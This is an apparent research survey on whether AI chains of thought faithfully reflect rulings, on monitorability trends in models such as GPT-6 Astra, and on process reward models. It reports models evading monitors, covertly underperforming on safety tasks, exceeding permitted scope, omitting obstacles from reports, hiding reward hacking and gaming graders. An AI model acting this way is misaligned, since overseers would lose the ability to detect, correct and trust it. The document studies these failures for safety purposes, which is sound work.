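A developer can adapt these methods to hazard rulings with little effort. An invented example is Tolvite, a grit for icy footpaths. Its dossier lists four facts: the grit contains phosphate, it dissolves in meltwater, it comes in blue bags, and the drains at the site run into a fishpond. The system restricts Tolvite at the site and gives this pathway: meltwater carries the grit through the drains to the pond, the phosphate feeds algae, bacteria use up the oxygen in the water as they break down dead algae, and the fish suffocate.

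Because Tolvite does not exist, the system cannot have memorised a ruling on it. The dossier contains only one route to harm, and under its instructions, the system should restrict a product only if the dossier supports every link. The tester then separately changes the blue bags to red, which should not matter, and deletes the statement about where the drains lead, which the second link needs. The pathway counts as changed only if its links change, not just its wording.

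| Change to the dossier | Ruling | Pathway | What the combination shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bags | Same | Same | The expected result. It does not show that the pathway produced the ruling. |
| Red bags | Same | Different | The links vary for no good reason, so the text is only loosely tied to the ruling. |
| Red bags | Different | Same | The colour affected the ruling and the pathway conceals it. This is the clearest sign of unfaithfulness. |
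| Red bags | Different | Different | The colour affected the ruling. Unless the new pathway mentions it, the system has probably fitted new links to a new ruling. |
| No drain fact | Same | Same | The system asserts a link without evidence, and neither text nor ruling responds to the gap. |
| No drain fact | Same | Different | The text follows the evidence but the ruling does not depend on it. The pathway looks like a rationalisation. |
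| No drain fact | Different | Same | The ruling depends on the drains, but the text still asserts the link and now contradicts the ruling. |
| No drain fact | Different | Different | The expected result if the system drops the second link and clears Tolvite. It fits a faithful pathway but does not prove one. |

Each version needs more than one run because a model's rulings vary from run to run. Suppose the system restricts Tolvite in 18 of 20 runs with the original dossier, 17 of 20 with red bags, and 4 of 20 without the drain fact. The difference between 18 and 17 is about half a standard error and could easily be chance, but the difference between 18 and 4 is more than six standard errors.

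Even with the best outcome, the missing fact might have changed the ruling and the text separately, without the text influencing the ruling. To check this, the tester can take the system's own pathway, alter the second link, remove the sentence that states the ruling, and ask the system for a decision based on the edited text. If the ruling never changes, the text probably didn't influence the original ruling. If it does change, the system can base a ruling on such a text, though it may merely be deferring to whatever it reads, as the models did with the anachronisms.

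*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) applies the same logic in two measures of a system that names the emotion in a face and lists the facial movements behind its judgement. The researchers removed the internal signal for one movement and checked whether that movement disappeared from the explanation. They also removed irrelevant signals and checked that the explanation kept the relevant movements. An explaining component trained only to name the movements present dropped the removed movement just 6 percent of the time, because it was filling in movements that usually go with the emotion. A system trained on many hazard reports could fill in the drains in the same way.

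Clearances need a different version of the test, because they may contain no pathway from which to remove a fact. The tester can start with a dossier that the system cleared and add a fact that opens a route to harm, such as a drain to the pond. If the system still clears the product, its earlier clearance is weak evidence that the product is safe. But the tester can only add routes she has thought of.

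## Are models' reasoning traces becoming harder to rely on?

A developer who tests a system with an invented dossier should repeat the test on every new model, because chains of thought have changed quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI judged leading models fairly monitorable. Nine months later, it released a model that was clearly harder to monitor than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests.

### An opportunity that might not last

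*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) warned that models' reasoning traces could become harder to rely on. The position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argued that when a system reasons in human language, observers can look for an intention to misbehave. They would still miss some misbehaviour, but the paper called the method promising enough to study and to use alongside other safeguards. Because the method might be fragile, the paper asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

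Developers introduced written reasoning to help models solve harder problems, not for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that the benefit to observers was a coincidence. A developer who finds a cheaper way to get the same performance therefore has a commercial reason to use it, even if it leaves less written reasoning to read. The Frontier Model Forum named commercial pressure as a threat in January 2026.

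Reasoning traces were already incomplete in 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests that April, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These omissions don't show that models can shape their reasoning text on purpose, which the next large study examined.

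### Reasoning to order

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought while still doing the task. OpenAI described the results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing collection with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it only in lower case, or to leave out the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics question. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

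Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models the researchers tested, including five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. OpenAI puts the scores for control over reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's figure is for "any current frontier model", so it may exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet as too old. By either figure, models controlled their reasoning much less than their final answers, where they followed instructions 37.8 to 69.3 percent of the time.

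The models understood the task. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted in its chain of thought that it had done so, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability scores by at most four percentage points. Researchers also used automated search to find prompts that would raise the scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered scores, and reinforcement learning cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than a factor of ten.

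OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that cannot keep one word out of its reasoning probably cannot keep a plan out of it either. This argument applies only to deliberate concealment. In the experiments with planted hints, models left out the hints' influence although nobody had told them to, and low controllability does not prevent that. OpenAI also admitted that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and promised to publish them for each new leading model as an early warning. The first score it published was 0.3 percent, for GPT-5.4 Thinking at a length of 10,000 characters.

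Two months later, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations, and examined five sources of evidence about AI systems: behaviour, chains of thought, internal activations, memory, and training for honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes.

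### GPT-6 Astra

The early warning came on 3 September 2026 in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The restriction on length matters because a short text is easier to control. If a model obeys in each sentence with probability 0.95, it obeys throughout about 60 percent of 10-sentence chains but only about 13 percent of 40-sentence chains. Astra writes less than its predecessors, so averaging over all lengths would have favored it. For the same reason, it is safer to compare its 60.9 percent with the results of the two older OpenAI models than with the 15.4 percent from March.

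Two examples in the card illustrate the number. In one, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning about a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought on whether and how to comply, then reasoned normally, while Astra alternated from the first letter. In the other, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly, presumably because it already knew the answer.

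Controllability measures how much a model can change its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. Monitors reading only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths, mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, much of the difference disappeared among the longer ones.

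Some of it remained, though, and one case closely resembles a hazard ruling. On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it, so a checker would have seen a normal argument. Sol's chain of thought did better, although Astra's final answers mentioned the intervention more often than Sol's did. A checker should therefore not assume that the chain of thought always discloses more than the final answer, even though keyword searches on earlier models suggested that it does.

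OpenAI then tested Astra under instructions to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and in some tests it completed a forbidden side task without triggering the most urgent alarm. Monitors with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught far more than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that the danger is mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

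That limit is only partly reassuring, because the number of such tasks is growing. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including ones that demand an immediate number. AISI's tests suggested that the length of task it can do this way, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had grown about tenfold. As systems improve in this way, they have to write out fewer calculations like the one for titanium dioxide.

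### Better behaviour, thinner evidence

The same model behaved better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's measures.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their form or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Runs in which the model looked for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Workplace tasks with an unintended harmful outcome, without extra instructions to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
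| Simulated coding tasks with a serious misconduct flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Simulated coding tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra largely on such results. The company regards a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer.

However, the two kinds of result are not independent. For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the model's chain of thought, so a model that writes less about what it is doing could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The second and third measures in the table are better evidence because they depend mostly on what the model did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of runs, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. It concluded that the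 low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags.

AISI's results were also mixed. In simulated security exercises, Astra exceeded the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules were more explicit. It often considered the scope in its chain of thought and then exceeded it. So a chain of thought that discusses a rule is weak evidence that the model will follow the rule.

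OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra worked oddly on some safety tasks, adding needless preliminary steps and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up experiment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, they gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when it was presented as capability work. Most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them. Sol had not shown the same pattern.

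Marcus Williams, who commented on the finding, saw no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it judges the tasks suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. If he is right, Astra was in effect making hazard rulings and enforcing them through poor work, without a justification that anyone could check. A rule requiring a harm pathway for every restriction would not have caught this, because Astra never announced a restriction, and only the comparison between matched tasks revealed the poor work.

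### Where the change comes from

Outside experts first suspected Astra's architecture. On the day Astra was released, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had built part of the model with a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, and that safety researchers were alarmed.

The number of layers in a model normally limits how much it can work out before it writes each token. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a leading model has perhaps 100. With recurrent depth, the model sends its internal result through some of the layers again before it writes. As an illustration, a model with 100 layers that ran 50 of them four times would have 250 successive steps per token instead of 100. The method worries people who read chains of thought because the intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which researchers are only beginning to learn to interpret. The safety classifier that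 reasoned in hidden states used a small version of the same idea.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's controllability. It is also fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on Astra's chain of thought by grading it directly. It had accidentally graded the chains of thought of earlier models, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses. Gizmodo reported that Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to models' greater intelligence, not their architecture.

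OpenAI's fuller study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, tracked what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control one. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and so did better base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. This fits with OpenAI's earlier denial, because a change in architecture can reduce the need for written reasoning without making that reasoning easier to control. But both abilities rose together in Astra, so their causes may be hard to separate completely.

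The finding about base models is probably the most troublesome for anyone hoping to stop the trend. Developers measure a base model by its perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

where the sum covers the N tokens of a test text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and lowering it is the whole purpose of the first stage of training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that it goes closely with ability to work without written reasoning. A developer can decide against recurrent depth, but can hardly decide against better base models without giving up much of the progress it is trying to make.

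The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March study, it sharply reduced controllability in a small model learning mathematics, but Astra's controllability rose during the same kind of training. The earlier result was one reason for optimism, but it evidently doesn't hold for every model and training programme.

OpenAI acknowledges that both quantities are proxies. Writing in alternating capitals is very different from concealing a motive, and a model that can conceal one may never do so. Inc. Russia, summarising the November study, notes that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The ideal experiment would test whether a model that pursues a bad goal of its own accord hides that goal, but researchers cannot produce such a model on demand. Even so, OpenAI concludes from the two proxies that models' chains of thought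 will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI's next major release did not reverse the trend. In November, the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. For a system that has to justify hazard rulings, these omissions matter as much as the monitoring result, because leaving an obstacle out of a report is the same kind of failure as leaving a harm pathway out of a ruling that something is safe.

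AISI also used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it read the full chain of thought as well. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, access to the reasoning had nearly always helped. OpenAI's card for the new model doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference, so the result may not generalise. AISI suspects that models from one family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

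*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, reports measurements from testing leading models before their release. It found that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, covers monitoring more broadly, including actions, outputs and any other available evidence. It cautions that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many of these techniques.

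### Can training restore it?

One encouraging result comes from Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

I(output; reasoning) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so the reward is high if reading the reasoning removes much of the uncertainty about the output. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it avoids training the model to suit a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested. Their chains of thought had become less monitorable, one after training to shorten them, one after training against a monitor, and one after training on synthetic documents.

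The method seems well suited to Astra's main weakness, that its chains of thought often contain too little information. It would help less with hazard rulings, where the reasons usually predict the ruling already. In the experiment with a prompt-safety model, a second classifier recovered the verdict from the masked reasons 97.5 percent of the time. If the two verdicts were equally common, reading the reasons reduced the uncertainty about the verdict from 1 bit to at most 0.17 bits. The reasons therefore carried at least 0.83 bits of information about the verdict, whether or not it was right, and more mutual information would hardly have improved them as evidence. The text also needs to reveal the facts and influences behind a ruling. Bakker and Anwar's results on a wider range of behaviour give some hope that it can, but they do not settle the question.

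A simpler measure is to have the model reason at greater length, since Astra's monitorability mostly recovered when its reasoning was longer. But the added text may be padding, so the developer would still have to check that it affects the ruling.

### When the text is all there is

When a system rules on an unforeseen method, its own writing may be the only support for the ruling. A checker could once treat the chain of thought as a partly independent check on the justification, because models had less control over it. In March 2026, models could control their final answers several times more often than their reasoning. Astra's score of 60.9 percent for controlling its reasoning is within the range those models reached for their answers. The tests differ in length and difficulty, but the two texts have clearly become more alike in how well models can control them, so agreement between them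 is weaker evidence.

Suppose that one ruling in five depends on something the system should have ignored, such as a note about what a senior chemist wants. A monitor reads the chain of thought and correctly passes 90 percent of the other rulings. If it misses 19 percent of the bad ones, the chance that a ruling it has passed is bad is

(0.2 × 0.19) ÷ (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

If it misses 51 percent, the chance is about 0.12. If it misses 90 percent, the chance is 0.2, the same as before anyone read anything. The two lower miss rates come from AISI's simulation, which concerned a different task, and the other numbers are invented.

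A checker who can test every link of a harm pathway against real-world evidence doesn't need to rely on the chain of thought. It matters most when a system clears a substance, because a clearance may have no pathway to test. The chain of thought was then her best chance of seeing which routes to harm the system had considered and why it had dismissed them. If a newer model clears the same substance with a nearly empty chain of thought, she can't tell whether it considered those routes without writing them down or never considered them, and a longer justification written afterwards wouldn't settle the question.

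## Does training on each step make a pathway more trustworthy?

If the chain of thought is becoming a weaker check on the justification, the links in the justification have to be more reliable. Developers might achieve this by rewarding a system for each sound link as well as for the right ruling. Researchers have tried this mainly in mathematics, where it has improved the written steps. However, a model trained for long against a step grader can learn to fool it.

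### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores every step. People can't score every solution a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their scoring.

To build an outcome reward model, researchers collect many solutions to problems with known answers, label each solution by whether its final answer is right, and train the model to predict that label. Training a process reward model requires a label for each step, usually from people. After each step of a new solution, the trained process model outputs the probability that the step is correct.

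The step scores have to be combined into one score for the whole solution. If four steps get 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, multiplying them gives 0.36, and taking the lowest gives 0.40. Multiplying is also how the probability of a route to harm is calculated. The product falls as the number of steps grows, so a system can raise its score by merging steps or leaving some out.

Developers can use these scores to select the highest-scoring of many solutions a model writes, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, but this also makes the model more likely to write text that the reward model overrates.

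### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and measured two error rates. The first was the share of wrong final answers. To measure the second, people read 200 solutions from each model that had correct final answers and counted those with at least one wrong step. Some versions used a reward model to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem, and the others used the most common answer.

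| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

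The first two versions gave about the same number of right answers, but the one trained only on answers reached them by faulty steps much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12 after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85 percent of the time and with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to the right answer. A hazard ruling usually has only two possible answers,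 so wrong steps will often lead to the right one, and training on outcomes alone would fully reward the system that restricted CFCs because of a syllable.

The raters also disagreed a good deal, even about school arithmetic. The 3.5 percent in the last row is an average. It would be 0.5 percent counting only solutions that both raters objected to, and 6.5 percent counting those that at least one objected to. Experts marking links in an unfamiliar branch of chemistry would probably disagree more.

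Uesato and colleagues give another argument for process supervision, which their experiment did not test. A system rewarded for results may learn to influence how people measure them. If a developer rewarded a research system for finishing projects without complaints, the system would gain by clearing methods whose harm appears only years later. Grading each link when the system writes it removes that incentive, provided the grader judges the link and not its outcome.

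### Eight hundred thousand labels

The best-known case for process supervision, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), came the next year. It used MATH, a much harder collection of problems, and models built on GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous), and the training used the labels only as far as the first wrong step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

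A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. Its choice had the right final answer 78.2 percent of the time. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model and 61.3 percent for the vote.

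The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained every small reward model on the same solutions, labelled either by step or by outcome. Process supervision still outperformed outcome supervision at every amount of data.

The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because such a solution must contain a step that the reward model had misjudged. In a simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. A developer could similarly train a grader of harm pathways using persuasive but refuted explanations, such as the claim that a colder stratosphere caused the ozone hole. But there are far fewer such explanations than wrong answers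 to mathematics problems.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them, and they judged success by the final answer. Their experiment therefore shows that scoring each step helps to find correct answers. It does not show whether steps stay sound when a model is trained against the reward model's scores, or how to judge a reward model without an answer key.

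### When a model trains against the grader

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its developers tried process reward models and gave them up for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a model trained against a learned grader "inevitably" finds ways to exploit it. The developers still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers. For training, they relied on fixed rules and comparison with known answers where those existed.

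Others have tried to automate the labelling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations reach it, the step gets 0.75. The label measures whether a step helps reach the answer, which in mathematics is usually close to whether the step is true.

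Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined how easily a model can exploit such graders. They tested process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen. Rewording or padding a solution hardly changed its score, and a good grader should ignore such changes. But when they attached the solution to an unrelated question, the Qwen grader often still scored it highly, while the Skywork grader's score fell by about 0.8. A grader with Qwen's weakness might approve a sound pathway for the wrong chemical.

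They then searched for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score from the smaller Skywork grader rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The strings were largely formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork grader's score rose from 0.29 to at most 0.35, and the Qwen grader's score fell.

The worst result came from reinforcement learning, where a small model trained on competition problems with a process reward model as its only source of reward. It reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of the problems. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. The model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning for the Skywork grader and very little for the Qwen grader, since a text that asserts almost nothing contains few errors.

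Tiwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that these graders detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. Both graders caught some of the logical faults, and the trained model would have solved few of these problems under any grader. But both habits it learned would be damaging in a harm pathway, because a checker could waste hours on an elaborate pathway and would find it hard to refute one that consists of "exposure may lead to adverse effects".

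Rewarding models for their written criticisms of answers has caused similar problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for criticisms matching those people had written. When the reward depended on how many of the human criticisms the model covered, the model wrote far too many criticisms. When criticisms that people had not made were also penalised, the model kept repeating the same point after long training. The reward for its criticisms rose while its final judgements got worse. Rewarding a hazard system for each route to harm it named would encourage long lists in the same way.

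A common precaution is to give credit for the steps only when a firmer check supports them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions a method for programming that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program works. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using process reward models naively as the main reward. A hazard ruling on an unforeseen method can't be checked this way, because there is no finished program to run.

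### Grading a whole proof

Harm pathways are more like proofs than sums, because both often lack a final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and to grade them. Experts first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A second model, the verifier, learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.

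At first the verifier's reward depended only on the predicted score. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score of 0 and justifying that score with a flaw that did not exist. Shao and colleagues then trained a third model to check whether the listed problems were real and whether they justified the score. The third model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The improvement is partly circular, since the verifier's reward included the same kind of rating.

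They also had the proof writer assess its own work. In simplified form, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. With m at its maximum of 1, a writer with a fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 for admitting it and 0 for claiming that the proof is perfect. If the proof has minor errors, admitting them brings 0.62 and claiming perfection brings 0.50 at most. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment brings 1.

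The finished system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It refined its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of rounds. If each check had a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw, independently of the others, the flaw would survive all 64 with a probability of 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 percent. This estimate doesn't hold if the checks share a blind spot, because repeating them wouldn't reveal a flaw that they all miss.

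This is the best evidence that training can improve a written argument without an answer key. Human experts as well as the verifier confirmed the competition results. The formula would also suit hazard rulings, because it rewards a system for saying which of its links are weak. But a careful reader can find the gap in a proof from the text alone, while checking a harm pathway can require outside evidence. In 1974, for example, rereading the argument could not have shown whether CFCs reach the stratosphere.

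Training a model to find faulty steps may not require grading each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model only for correctly judging whole solutions, and the judgments of single steps in its written reasoning also became more accurate. This fits the surprising result from 2022 and probably has the same limit, since the method needs problems where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

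### Which links could anyone grade?

Tolvite, the invented grit for icy footpaths, can illustrate what a grader of harm pathways would face. Suppose its dossier now includes quantities and mentions a new binder. All the figures are invented.

| Link | Who could grade it | Against what | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The site spreads 50 kg a winter, and 2 percent of that is phosphorus, so it spreads 1 kg of phosphorus. | A simple program | Delivery records and the label | Seconds |
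| 2. Half of the phosphorus reaches the fishpond through the drains. | A surveyor | The drainage plan and samples of meltwater | Days |
| 3. In a pond of 1,000 m³, that adds 0.5 mg per litre. | A simple program | Arithmetic | Seconds |
| 4. The new binder keeps the phosphorus in a form that algae can use until summer. | Nobody yet | An experiment in tanks | Months |
| 5. That much phosphorus makes algae multiply. | A freshwater ecologist | Studies of similar ponds | Hours |
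| 6. As the algae decay, bacteria use up the oxygen and the fish suffocate. | A biology student | A textbook | Minutes |

Links 1 and 3 need no learned grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for using fixed programs wherever possible, because a learned judge of steps is as open to gaming as a learned judge of answers. Links 5 and 6 need a grader that compares the claim with published research. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a grader for a similar purpose, to judge whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) applies process supervision to written biological protocols, with a grader that marks each step, names the type of error, and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

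Link 4 may decide the ruling, and existing methods would give it conflicting labels. *VersaPRM* (2025) extends process reward models beyond mathematics. Under its labelling instructions, a step counts as good only if someone can verify it quickly, and as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. That rule is reasonable for exam questions, but in 1974 it would have labelled the central claims of the ozone pathway bad. A system trained under it would learn to avoid any link that needed an experiment.

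Labels from continuations would err in the opposite direction. If the answer key says Tolvite should be restricted, most continuations from link 4 will end in a restriction, so the link gets a high mark whether or not the binder works that way. A system trained on such labels would learn to write links that lead to the expected ruling. Finally, a learned grader might grade the sentence by how closely it resembles correct sentences about other binders.

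The accurate label for link 4 is "untested". PRM800K's neutral label is a precedent because it let the developers postpone deciding how to count an ambiguous step. A justification with a link marked "untested" could then prompt the experiment or a temporary restriction, without the system having to classify the link as true or false.

Process supervision can make a pathway sounder and perhaps easier to follow, but a grader that reads only the written steps cannot reward completeness. For example, a 1984 clearance of CFCs based on accurate gas chemistry would have scored well on every step, despite what it left out.

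### Penalising bad thoughts

Apart from whether the graded steps are true, training on them can make a model harder to monitor. Rewarding reasoning that looks right can teach the model to hide reasoning that looks wrong.

The main evidence is from Bowen Baker and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). They were training a reasoning model to write code that passed a set of tests, and the model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the task. It often wrote plainly in its chain of thought that it was doing this. GPT-4o, an older model, monitored the transcripts and detected far more cheating when given the chain of thought than when given only the model's actions.

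The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The model cheated less and completed somewhat more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating, because the chain of thought no longer mentioned it. The monitor read only the chain of thought, and one that also saw the actions would have caught some of these cases. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chains of thought of leading models.

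The same could happen to a hazard system whose chain of thought mentions that a senior chemist wants a solvent restricted. If the developer penalises such sentences, the system may stop deferring to the chemist or only stop mentioning him, and the text looks the same either way.

Some pressure on reasoning text gives the model no obvious reason to hide anything. For example, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 rewarded its reasoning for staying in one language, because it had tended to mix several. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered programming results. Such a reward makes the text more legible but not more faithful.

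### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers can break this rule without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the mistake with a new automated system that scans training runs for such errors. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

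Redwood Research, a safety organisation that reviewed a draft, mostly agreed. It considered two pieces of evidence moderately strong: graders with access to the chain of thought gave much the same rewards as graders without it, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about level during the affected training. Redwood estimated that OpenAI's investigation removed 80 percent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

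Redwood Research's main criticism was that both measurements could miss something rare. Graders that could see the reasoning affected 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1 percent of those attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those cases, the model might learn never to write this again. The monitorability score would stay the same because it measures other things. Redwood Research thought it unlikely that the training had suppressed anything so worrying, and put the chance at perhaps 3 percent.

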